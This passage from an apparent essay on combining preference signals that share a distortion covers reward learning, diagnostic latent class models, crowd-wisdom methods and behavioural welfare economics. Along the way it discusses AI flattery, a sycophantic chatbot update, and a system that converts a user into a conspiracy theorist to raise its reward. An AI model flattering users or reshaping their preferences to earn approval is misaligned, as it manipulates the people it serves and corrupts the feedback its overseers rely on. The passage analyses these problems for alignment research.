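If the sources do bear on the same question, a rough calculation shows how to weigh them. Suppose three signals indicate that the chatbot's advice is good and the technician's check indicates that it is not. As in the earlier example about Ruth, each working signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a distortion that makes all three signals favourable whatever the truth. The check is also right 80 per cent of the time, but the distortion cannot affect it. The three signals give a likelihood ratio of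 about 3 in favour of the advice, and the check gives a ratio of 4 against it. Starting from even odds, the probability that the advice is good is 42 per cent, so the check slightly outweighs the three signals combined.

The answer depends on how likely the distortion is and how accurate the technician is. If the chance of a distortion is 5 per cent, the probability that the advice is good rises to 70 per cent. The advice is equally likely to be good or bad when that chance is about 14 per cent. If the distortion is as likely as first assumed but the technician is right only 60 per cent of the time, the probability that the advice is good is 66 per cent. An investigator therefore needs to know both how accurate the dissenting signal is and whether the distortion can affect it, and a positive control is a good way to find out. The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off were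 probably harder to flatter than ordinary users, but OpenAI had no such measure of how reliable their unease was.

The best test is to remove the suspected cause and see which signals change. If Ruth's orders, answers and ratings at work all favour light roast but she drinks her dark roast faster at home, the company could offer her a month of private deliveries. If her other signals then shift towards dark roast, her colleagues were probably distorting them. If they don't change, that explanation fails, and the company can test the next suspected cause.

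## Combine signals without counting one error several times

With or without such tests, researchers still have to combine several signals into one estimate. Most methods treat each signal as independent evidence. If the signals share a distortion, these methods count the same error once for each signal it affects, and each count makes the estimate look more certain.

### How reward learners combine feedback

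Researchers who train robots often meet this problem, because people express their wishes in many ways, such as showing a robot what to do, choosing between two of its attempts, pushing its arm aside or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to treat all of these as the same kind of evidence. For each piece of feedback, the designer works out which options the person had and what the robot would have done under each. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the designer treats the choice as a preference for a robot that stops over one that carries on with its plan.

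The person chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is how much they value the result and *β* is their rationality level. If *β* is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very high, they almost always choose the option they value most. When they value one of two options one point more than the other, they choose it 73 per cent of the time if *β* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is 3.

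To combine several pieces of feedback, the robot multiplies their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues state that this requires the observations to be independent once the reward is known. Suppose we knew exactly how much Ruth likes light roast. The condition fails if learning that she had ordered too much of it would still lead us to expect an overgenerous rating, which happens whenever her colleagues influence both her order and her rating.

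Ignoring this makes the robot overconfident. Suppose Ruth values light roast either one point more than dark or one point less, and *β* is 1. One choice of light has a likelihood ratio of *e*, or about 2.7, in favour of her preferring light. Three independent choices have a ratio of *e*³, or about 20. But if the second and third choices only repeat whatever produced the first, the ratio should still be 2.7. If the robot multiplies the three ratios anyway, it gets 20, the same result as if it had seen one choice and thought Ruth three times as rational as she is.

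### What the experiments have tested

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) uses this multiplication to learn from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts the agent. The paper tests the method on six simulated tasks, including navigating small grids and landing a spacecraft. In the grids, demonstrations gave a reliable estimate of the reward along the expert's route but little information about anywhere else, ratings identified the goal, and stops showed what to avoid. Using all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best performance on four of the six tasks, but demonstrations alone worked better for landing the spacecraft.

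Some of the benefit came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount constant, a single informative type of feedback often beat a mixture on the grid tasks, but mixtures matched or beat the best single type on the other tasks.

They also corrupted the feedback without telling the learner, for example by making the simulated person choose almost at random. When they corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, the learner that used all four types of feedback kept at least 90 per cent of its performance in two of the grids. Learners that used only the corrupted type kept between 10 and 79 per cent. The combined learner was most vulnerable to corrupted demonstrations, which cut its performance to between 38 and 50 per cent of its normal level. Corrupting all four types at once did about the same damage.

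This is good evidence that other signals can make up for one bad one, but not evidence about shared distortions. The researchers generated the simulated feedback to meet the independence condition, so even when all four types were corrupt, they were not biased towards the same wrong answer. Baur and colleagues say that real human feedback may be systematically biased, and leave that to future work.

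In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of situations, and preferences between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the models' scores. Training on the average score worked as well as the best single type for a simulated running robot, but no better than the typical single type for a walking robot. In an early trial, pairs of types that excluded corrections, the weakest type, did better than either type alone.

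Averaging signals avoids the false certainty that comes from multiplying them, but it does not reduce a shared error. Metz and colleagues added only random noise, so their results don't show how much a shared error matters. They mention that their six feedback types describe roughly the same set of behaviours and should therefore carry similar biases. They saw this as partly an advantage because it made the types easier to compare.

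### What fitting a rationality level repairs

If multiplying makes people look too rational, one remedy is to measure how rational they are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues did this separately for each type of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They gave people a known goal, observed how well the people's feedback served it, and chose the *β* that fitted best.

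The researchers expected biases to affect some types of feedback more than others, and some types to be harder to give. Their study of seven people fits the second expectation. Participants were nearly perfect at comparing two routes through a grid but worse at demonstrating a route with controls that the researchers had deliberately made slippery. Fitting *β* improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons.

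Setting *β* too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone chooses between two options and picks the one that is worse for them by one point. If *β* is 1, the probability of that choice given their true preferences is 27 per cent, so the mistake is unremarkable. If *β* is 5, the probability is 0.7 per cent, and the system will almost rule out their true preferences.

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting *β* helped when people neglected the future or judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the fitted system often performed much worse than one given the true bias. This makes sense because lowering *β* makes the system rely less on a signal without correcting the direction of its error. When people neglected the future to an extreme degree, the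 fitted model described their behaviour well but could not identify their goals, because every candidate goal explained the behaviour about equally well.

More importantly here, fitting *β* one type at a time measures how large each signal's errors are, but not whether the signals share those errors. It may also get the size wrong. If the coffee company asked Ruth, as a calibration task, to choose coffee for an imaginary customer who likes dark roast, her colleagues would have no reason to disapprove of her choice, and the distortion might not appear.

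### Add the distortion to the calculation

The direct solution is to include the shared distortion as another unknown. Put Ruth's preference on a scale where positive numbers favor light roast and negative numbers favor dark. Before seeing any evidence, the company expects a preference of 0, with a variance of 1. Her orders, questionnaire answers and ratings at work each equal her preference, plus a distortion shared by all three, plus separate noise. The distortion and each noise term also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as in the first model of agreement. The preference, distortion and noise terms are all normally distributed and independent. All three signals are +1.

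The calculation uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, and each piece is weighted by its precision. If the company ignores the distortion, it assigns a precision of 1 to its prior expectation and to each of the three signals, for a total of 4. The estimate is then 3/4, with a variance of 1/4.

To allow for the distortion, the company should treat the three signals as one average. The error variance of that average in the first model was 1 + 1/*n*, which is 4/3 here, so its precision is 3/4 and the total precision is 7/4. The estimate is (3/4)/(7/4), or 0.43, with a variance of 0.57.

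Suppose the company also learns how quickly Ruth gets through each coffee at home, where her colleagues can't influence her. This signal has as much noise as the others but no distortion, and its value is −1. If the company ignores the distortion in the other signals, its estimate becomes (3 − 1)/5, or 0.40. If it allows for the distortion, its estimate becomes (3/4 − 1)/(11/4), or −0.09.

| How the company treats the errors | Estimate from three signals | Variance | Estimate with the fourth signal | Variance |
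|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the distortion | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fits the size of each signal's errors but assumes they are separate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Allows for a shared distortion | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

The probability that Ruth prefers the light coffee is 81 per cent in the top row and 44 per cent in the bottom row. The more likely preference changes, but 44 per cent is close to even, so the main correction is to the company's confidence. The middle row shows the best result the company could get by fitting a rationality level to each signal. The company would correctly find that the errors in each of the first three signals have a variance of 2, but it would still count the shared part of those errors three times and conclude that she probably prefers light.

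In the bottom row, the signal from home counts for more than the other three combined. This would be true however many signals the company collected at work, because the precision of their average always stays below 1, the precision of the home signal. The same calculation also estimates the distortion. With only the three work signals, the estimate is 0.43, the same as for the preference, because those signals give no way to tell the two apart. Adding the home signal raises it to 0.82, so most of Ruth's apparent enthusiasm at work now looks like her colleagues' influence.

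### Where the size of the distortion comes from

The calculation needed a variance for the distortion but, as in the first model, the company can learn from the three distorted signals only that preference and distortion have a combined variance of 2. If all of that variance comes from preference, three readings of +1 give an estimate of 0.86 for Ruth. If half comes from preference and half from distortion, the estimate is 0.43, and if all of it comes from distortion, the estimate is 0. The estimate therefore depends on how the company's prior beliefs divide the variance between preference and distortion.

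The company can estimate the shared distortion if it has a signal it knows to be unaffected, such as the one from home. The distorted signals would have a covariance of 2 with each other but only 1 with the home signal, and the difference is the variance of the distortion. As before, the company must also rule out that the home signal is just a weak measure of preference. It could also run a randomised test by giving half its customers private deliveries. If this removed the distortion completely, the covariances in that half would fall from 2 to 1.

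Some recent methods avoid the problem by making assumptions about the errors. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) deals with reward models that learn irrelevant features of answers. It acknowledges that the unbiased features are generally impossible to identify without some measure of the irrelevant ones or further assumptions. It therefore compares several human labellers and, under certain conditions, treats the features that influence all of them as the unbiased ones. This removes quirks specific to one labeller but would keep a weakness for flattery that they all share.

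*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead lets each source have its own distorted reward function, but caps the total amount by which the source's answers can depart from the ideal over training. The cap suits occasional mistakes better than a constant bias. A bias that shifts every comparison by 5 percentage points adds up to 0.5 after ten comparisons and 50 after a thousand, so it would eventually exceed any fixed cap.

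### The same problem in medicine

Doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease but no gold standard, meaning a test they can treat as correct. Statisticians use latent class models to estimate each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. The simplest version assumes that the tests err independently of one another, given whether the patient has the disease.

The coffee company could do the same with three signals that each point to light or dark. Suppose half its customers prefer light, and each signal is right 80 per cent of the time, except that for one customer in five a distortion makes all three point to light. The simplest latent class model would produce these estimates from a very large sample:

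| | Truth | Estimate assuming independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who prefer light | 50% | 56% |
| Light drinkers whom a signal identifies correctly | 84% | 89% |
| Dark drinkers whom a signal mistakes for light drinkers | 36% | 22% |
| Chance that a customer prefers light when all three signals point to it | 75% | 99% |

The model overstates the signals' accuracy, and the last row shows the result for a single customer. Checking the model against the data would not reveal this, because it fits them perfectly. Three signals with two possible readings each have eight combinations, and because the frequencies must add up to 100 per cent, only seven of them are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of light drinkers and two error rates for each signal. Adding a term for shared errors would create more unknowns than independent frequencies. *An Iterative, Frequentist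 Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same difficulty in veterinary testing, where the model has no unique solution once the extra term is added.

A few more tests may not help much. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about how errors are related can bias estimates of both the tests' accuracy and how common the disease is. With few tests, the usual ways of comparing models may not identify the right assumption. Few people who study preferences have ten separate signals, and according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, distinguishing between two common forms of dependence is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer.

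Errors are not always correlated. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared ways of reading a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. A model that wrongly assumes errors are independent can still be useful. In simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, such a model did much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. So a company that suspects its signals share a distortion should not respond by treating one of them as the truth.

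The most useful remedy is to obtain the right answer for a few cases. In a follow-up summarised by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that when even a small percentage of patients had a gold-standard result, the estimates depended little on how the errors were assumed to be related. The coffee company might give a random sample of customers both roasts at home for a month, in plain bags, and record which they finish. This is a gold standard only if everyone accepts that those conditions show what customers really prefer.

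### Ask people what others will say

Another method uses people's predictions of each other's answers to look for signs of a shared error. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask everyone for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

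Suppose 100 people rate whether the main claim in an AI system's answer is true. The claim is false but has an impressive citation. Sixty-five people don't open the citation and vote "true". They expect 85 per cent of the group to do the same. The other 35 open it, see that it doesn't support the claim and vote "false". Because they expect most people not to check, they predict that 70 per cent will vote "true". On average, the group predicts that about 80 per cent will vote "true" and 20 per cent "false". "False" actually gets 35 per cent, so it wins because it is more popular than predicted, even though most people voted "true".

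Prelec and colleagues explain the theory with a biased coin. Suppose people know that 60 per cent of a group would say "true" if a claim were false and 90 per cent would if it were correct, but they don't know whether the claim is correct. Their predictions of the vote will fall between 60 and 90 per cent. If the claim is false, the actual vote will be close to 60 per cent, below the average prediction. The majority says "true" in both cases, so a majority vote can't distinguish between them.

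In tests on 490 questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, with reductions of 48 per cent for state capitals and 14 per cent for general knowledge. The art questions most resemble the problem of shared distortions. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess that it is cheap. A vote then counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

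The method works only if some people have evidence the majority lacks. In the example, the 35 people who opened the citation reduced the vote for "true" and knew that others would probably be fooled. If nobody had opened it, everyone would have voted "true" and expected everyone else to agree, so the method would have had no surprise to detect. In theory, it is guaranteed only to find the best answer given the evidence people have. The predictions must also be informative. The economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT that if people have no idea what others think and guess a 50–50 split, the method just returns the majority's answer.

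This limits the method's use for preferences. It suits questions with one right answer for everyone, such as whether an AI system's claim is true or whether its program works. If the company asked customers whether they prefer light roast, a surprisingly high number of votes for dark would mean only that people underestimate how many others like it. The method also combines answers from many people, so it can't weigh Ruth's orders against her ratings. Nor does it work when users rate their own conversations with a flattering chatbot, because each user judges a different conversation and no informed minority has checked the same answer.

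### Widen the estimate, measure something else or wait

When the company has no unaffected channel, experiment or informed minority, it can at least avoid reporting more certainty than it has. The variances in the table are not enough for this, because the formulas treat the typical size of each error as known. As a result, the variances fall in every row when the fourth signal is added, even though it contradicts the other three and such a contradiction is often a reason to doubt the assumed error sizes.

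Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. Multiplying two confident but incompatible pieces of evidence makes every possible preference look very unlikely, so the highest-ranked one may mean little. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend falling back on a wider range of possibilities that includes both sources' conclusions and the compromises between them.

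In another of their examples, an assistant has to book a flight for someone who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. The one-hour flight is best if she cares only about speed, the nine-hour flight if she cares only about price, and the five-hour flight if she values saving an hour as much as saving a dollar. The assistant should keep all of these possibilities open and ask her before booking.

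However, this approach widens the range only when sources disagree, so it doesn't help when a shared distortion makes them agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a system to act confidently when its sources recommend the same behaviour, since otherwise it would never do anything useful. They acknowledge that this is a problem if both sources recommend something bad. To guard against that, an investigator has to widen the range according to how likely a shared cause is, even when the sources agree.

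In the worked example, the company would also learn much more from an undistorted signal than from another distorted one. After three distorted signals, the variance of the estimate is 0.57. A fourth would reduce it only to 0.56, but an undistorted signal would reduce it to 0.36. If the company values each unit of variance reduction equally, it should be willing to pay about 13 times as much for the undistorted signal.

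Whether to act before getting that signal depends on what the company would lose by being wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. They suggest that a system should start its task but pause before any step that would prevent it from serving another plausible preference later. The company risks little by choosing Ruth's bag for next month, but much more by closing its dark roast line. Even pausing can do harm if the company keeps sending her only light roast, because her taste may adapt to it. The company should therefore send her both light and dark roast while it waits.

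## Decide which conditions reveal a person's preference

When the coffee company corrected Ruth's signals from work, it assumed that her drinking at home was undistorted. Suppose it now gives her a month of private deliveries, and her orders, answers, ratings and smiles all shift from light roast to dark. The company has learned that her colleagues influence every signal. But she may prefer dark roast and hide this at work, or she may enjoy light roast more when she shares it with people who love it. Both explanations fit the shift, so the company must make a further judgement before it treats home as the reference condition.

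Randomised experiments have the same limit. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses one in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and various sums of money gave it a median value of $3.12. Others received the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, so the options were the same. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

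Some mistakes are easier to identify. Energy suppliers often sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers frequently fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by final price, whatever anyone thinks of them. There is no similar way to rank a mug against money, or light roast coffee against dark.

### Set aside suspect choices and see what remains

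Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options without identifying a true preference. They distinguish the options from *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of a list or the time at which someone chooses, which may affect a choice but which the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are. The analyst discards choices made under suspect conditions, then ranks option A above option B only if the person never picks B when both are available.

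Suppose Ruth picks light roast at work and dark roast at home, and never picks decaf when either roast is available. If the company counts all her choices, both roasts rank above decaf, but neither ranks above the other. If it discards her choices at work, dark roast ranks first, and if it discards her choices at home, light roast ranks first.

The ranking may have gaps, but it can't be circular as long as Ruth would always pick one of the available options. If light ranked above dark, dark above decaf and decaf above light, she could not pick any of the three when all were available, because each would be ruled out by another.

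The same approach works for amounts of money. In a 2016 article, Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the conditions. An analyst who has no reason to discard any of these answers concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because they overlooked or forgot something or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. A simple test of what the person knew can provide evidence of a misunderstanding. When people disagree about whether a condition makes choices unreliable, the analyst can check whether including those choices changes the conclusion.

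This standard works better for some shared distortions than for others. It gives a clear reason to discard purchases by shoppers who overlooked a tax, or approval of a program by raters who missed its errors. But Ruth knows which coffee she is ordering at work and what her colleagues think of it, so the standard gives no such reason to discard her orders.

Bernheim and Rangel also suggest asking whether a condition would matter in the same way if someone else made the choice. If Ruth's colleagues look down on anyone who drinks dark roast, she would face their disapproval even if the office manager had ordered it for her. Their disapproval is part of what drinking dark roast at work is like, so the company should treat dark roast at work and dark roast at home as different goods. If they look down only on people who order it, their disapproval is an ancillary condition.

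Bernheim and Rangel doubt that the company can settle the matter by asking Ruth which of her choices should count, because her answer would be another choice, made under its own conditions. She might favour light roast when asked at work and dark roast when asked at home. Asking her which of those answers to respect would raise the same problem again.

The method also fails when a distortion is present under every condition. If Ruth chose coffee only in front of her colleagues, she might always pick light, and the method would rank light unambiguously above dark.

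### Learn from people whom the frame does not sway

Bernheim and Rangel's method requires knowing what one person would choose under several conditions, but most datasets record each person only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an analyst can learn from such data.

Suppose a company randomly shows each customer one of two web pages offering options A and B. One page recommends A, and 70 per cent of customers who see it choose A. The other makes no recommendation, and 40 per cent of customers who see it choose A. Assume that the recommendation pushes some people towards A and none away from it.

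The 40 per cent who choose A without a recommendation would then also choose it with one, and the 30 per cent who choose B despite the recommendation would also choose B without it. The remaining 30 per cent switch to A when it is recommended. Among the 70 per cent who choose consistently, A's share is 40/(40 + 30), or 57 per cent. Among all customers, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if every switcher prefers B, to 70 per cent, if every switcher prefers A.

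To extend the 57 per cent to the switchers, the company has to assume that the recommendation is equally likely to sway people who prefer A and people who prefer B. Goldin and Reck call this assumption *consistency independence* and expect it to fail often. For instance, people who prefer B may have strong reasons and ignore the recommendation, while people who prefer A may hardly care and follow whatever the page suggests. The switchers would then mostly prefer A, and the true share preferring A would be above 57 per cent.

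These results also depend on the assumption that the recommendation never pushes people away from A. If some customers do the opposite of what a page recommends, 57 per cent is only the lowest possible share of consistent choosers who prefer A, and the share of all customers who prefer A could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent.

A second experiment can provide evidence about the switchers. Suppose the company gives some customers more time, and 55 per cent of them choose A with the recommendation and 45 per cent without it. Then 45 per cent always choose A, 45 per cent always choose B and 10 per cent switch. The share who always choose A has risen by 5 percentage points and the share who always choose B by 15, so extra time has made another 20 per cent of customers consistent. Only a quarter of these former switchers prefer A, so the 57 per cent was too high for them. This assumes that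 extra time makes nobody easier to sway and doesn't change which option anyone prefers.

Goldin and Reck apply their method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1 per cent joined, compared with 85.9 per cent who stayed in when they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. Under the same assumptions as before, 63.2 per cent would have made the same decision under either rule, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to join.

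Consistency independence looks doubtful here, because groups with more consistent employees also had a higher share who preferred to join. When Goldin and Reck instead assumed that it held among employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, they estimated that 75.0 per cent of the whole workforce preferred to join. The estimate was 69.2 per cent when they assumed that, within such groups, people resist the default only because they have more to gain from doing so. A majority prefers to join under each of these assumptions, but we can't tell from these data how large it is.

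The method corrects only for the frame that varies. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who ignore the default but are too impatient to save as much as they would like, so their choices are consistent but mistaken. Similarly, customers who choose light roast on both web pages may do so because the subscription has sent them little else for six months.

### Whether there is an undistorted preference to find

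Some researchers doubt that a fixed preference exists behind the distortions. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over a long shot with a large prize, but put a higher price on the long shot. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when they choose and to the prize when they name a price.

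Lichtenstein and Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. If so, people may construct a choice and a price separately, and the two can differ without either mismeasuring a preference that already existed. The same could be true of statements, ratings and emotional reactions. Agreement between these signals might then show only that the circumstances led people to weigh the options in similar ways.

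Infante and colleagues make a related criticism of *preference purification*, the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that it assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Removing the shell is supposed to reveal complete and stable preferences, but nobody has shown that this agent exists or explained how its mind would work.

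Their main example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but that knowledge may not settle how to weigh pleasure against health. If it doesn't, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. Joe's choice might therefore depend just as much on the display even if all his mistakes were removed.

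One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on flawless reasoning. This avoids the odd psychology, but coherence alone rarely shows which attitude to change. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations or $7.12 in both.

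*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty of inferring what is good for people from choices that depend on context as a conflict between two principles. An analyst has to rely either on the principle that what is good for people does not vary with context or on the principle that their own choices determine it.

Another reply is that preferences are only partly constructed. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that inherent preferences, or dispositions, also have a large effect on choices. This is plausible for Ruth, who may have a lasting dislike of bitterness even if she has never worked out how much it matters compared with price. If so, an investigator could reliably recover some of her preferences but find no settled answer about others.

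Orderly choice data from a large group cannot show whether its members have stable preferences. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) imagine two populations offered chicken, steak and frogs' legs. In the first, half always prefer chicken to steak, half always prefer steak to chicken, and everyone likes frogs' legs least. In the second, half choose chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other half do the reverse. Both populations produce the same totals for every menu, although nobody in the second has a stable ranking. An investigator would have to track each person's choices across menus to tell the populations apart.

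Bernheim accepts much of the criticism. The 2016 article calls true preferences fictions that may still be useful in models, and suggests that people weigh the many parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. It still recommends respecting the choices of people who correctly understand their options. If those choices vary with context, the analyst reports a range, as with the object worth $3 to $5. In Joe's case, this approach leaves cake and fruit unranked.

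Bernheim also argues that choices should be the standard, with happiness ratings only as supporting evidence. People choosing for themselves weigh their experience for the same purpose as someone choosing on their behalf. When they rate their happiness, the answer depends on how they understand the word and the scale. For example, people with a colostomy, a surgical opening for bodily waste, report being about as happy as everyone else, but many would pay large sums to have it reversed. They may have adjusted the scale to what is now normal for them. The argument is strongest when an investigator has to choose something for a person, and weaker when the aim is to learn how that person feels.

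Sugden would rather judge institutions by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy preferences. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative has its own limitations. Either way, Sugden's approach would not help a company decide which coffee to put in Ruth's next parcel.

### The wine drinker

The wine experiments, in which people enjoyed the same wine more when they thought it was expensive, are a hard case for both sides. Suppose a restaurant tells Tom that a €3 wine costs €18. He orders it, enjoys it and gives it a high rating.

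Purification works well for Tom's order. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect ones, about the means of getting them. Someone who picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas has misjudged the box, but she still knows which fruit she likes. Tom made a similar mistake about the bottle, and he would probably agree if he learned that the shop next door sells the same wine for €3. Critics of purification can also object to the false price, because they don't have to claim to know his inner preferences to say that the restaurant deceived him.

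His enjoyment is harder to interpret. A blind tasting is also a context, and an unusual one, so it may not show how much he really likes the wine, though a purifier might say it would. It may not support the idea that the high price inflated his pleasure much either, because Schmidt and colleagues' tasters scored the wines nearly as high blind as with the high price.

Now suppose the wine really costs €18, and Tom knows that the price adds to his pleasure and is happy to pay for that. He hasn't misunderstood anything, so his choice counts by Bernheim's standard. Anyone who calls the extra pleasure a distortion has to explain why expectations should not contribute to enjoyment. That explanation would rest on a view about what makes an experience good, which further measurements of Tom could not confirm.

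The critics therefore have the more convincing account of his pleasure, while the purifiers have the more convincing account of his purchase. The best reference condition for prediction is the one in which people will use the product, so a restaurant with an honest wine list can rely on tastings that show the true prices.

### When the person's preferences change

A person's preferences also change over time, sometimes because of the system that is learning them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger.

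In this model, a person is always in some cognitive state *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, which gives a value to everything the system might do. An action can change both the outside world and the person's state. To judge a course of action, a designer has to choose which state's reward function to use for each step, then add up the values. This makes the choice of reference condition explicit.

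Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If we score each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, the total is zero after two theories and positive from the third onwards, so the best policy is to convert him. If we score every moment by his original preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone.

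Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria:

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
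| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still allows quick forms of influence, and makes the system less capable |
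| Privileged reward | One state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often allows only doing nothing |

Several current methods resemble criteria near the top of the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Standard training on human feedback is close to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

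Under initial reward, a system gains nothing by changing the preferences it will be judged by, but those preferences may themselves need to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants most of all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

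A system with a myopic reward looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan a long campaign to change someone. But it will still choose clickbait if that gets the most clicks now, because it doesn't account for users trusting it less later.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow only influence that is clearly welcome. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by the person's preferences in every state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one state without making it worse for another.

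For example, suppose Ruth originally values a bag of dark roast at 3 and a bag of light roast at −1, but after six months of light roast these values would be reversed. Getting no coffee is worth 0 to her at both times. The original Ruth and the later Ruth would each prefer no coffee to only the roast she dislikes, but both would accept any mixture between a quarter and three-quarters dark. If each valued the roast she dislikes at −4 instead of −1, no mixture would satisfy both, and the company could only send nothing.

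Carroll and colleagues conclude that each criterion either permits unwanted influence in some situations or is too cautious to be useful. They built their examples to show that these failures can happen, so the results don't show how often they would. The initial-reward criterion, for instance, may work well for a task that ends before anyone's preferences have time to change. The model also assumes that the designer knows all the reward functions and can define what doing nothing would mean. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the problem remains even with complete knowledge, uncertainty about preferences can't be its cause.

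They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. If Bob dreaded piano lessons at first and came to love them, few people would object to a system that got him through the first one. An investigator can't distinguish this case from the conspiracy theories by the numbers alone, and so needs a view about which ways of changing someone are legitimate. The model also gives people no direct way to say how they would like their preferences to change.

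The cap on influence proposed in *Constructive Alignment* is less strict than constrained real-time reward, which allows no influence. But a cap alone doesn't distinguish legitimate ways of changing someone from illegitimate ones.

### What to record

An investigator should write down the reference condition before seeing the results, together with the judgements behind it, so that anyone who disagrees can see exactly where. The record for Ruth might look like this:

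| What to record | Entry for Ruth |
|---|---|
| The decision that the inference will inform | Which coffee to send to her home |
| The reference condition and the reason for it | A month of both roasts at home in plain bags, because she will drink the coffee there |
| What counts as part of the option | Its taste and its effect on her sleep, but not the words on the bag |
| Responses to set aside, with evidence | Ratings she gave before she noticed that light roast was disturbing her sleep |
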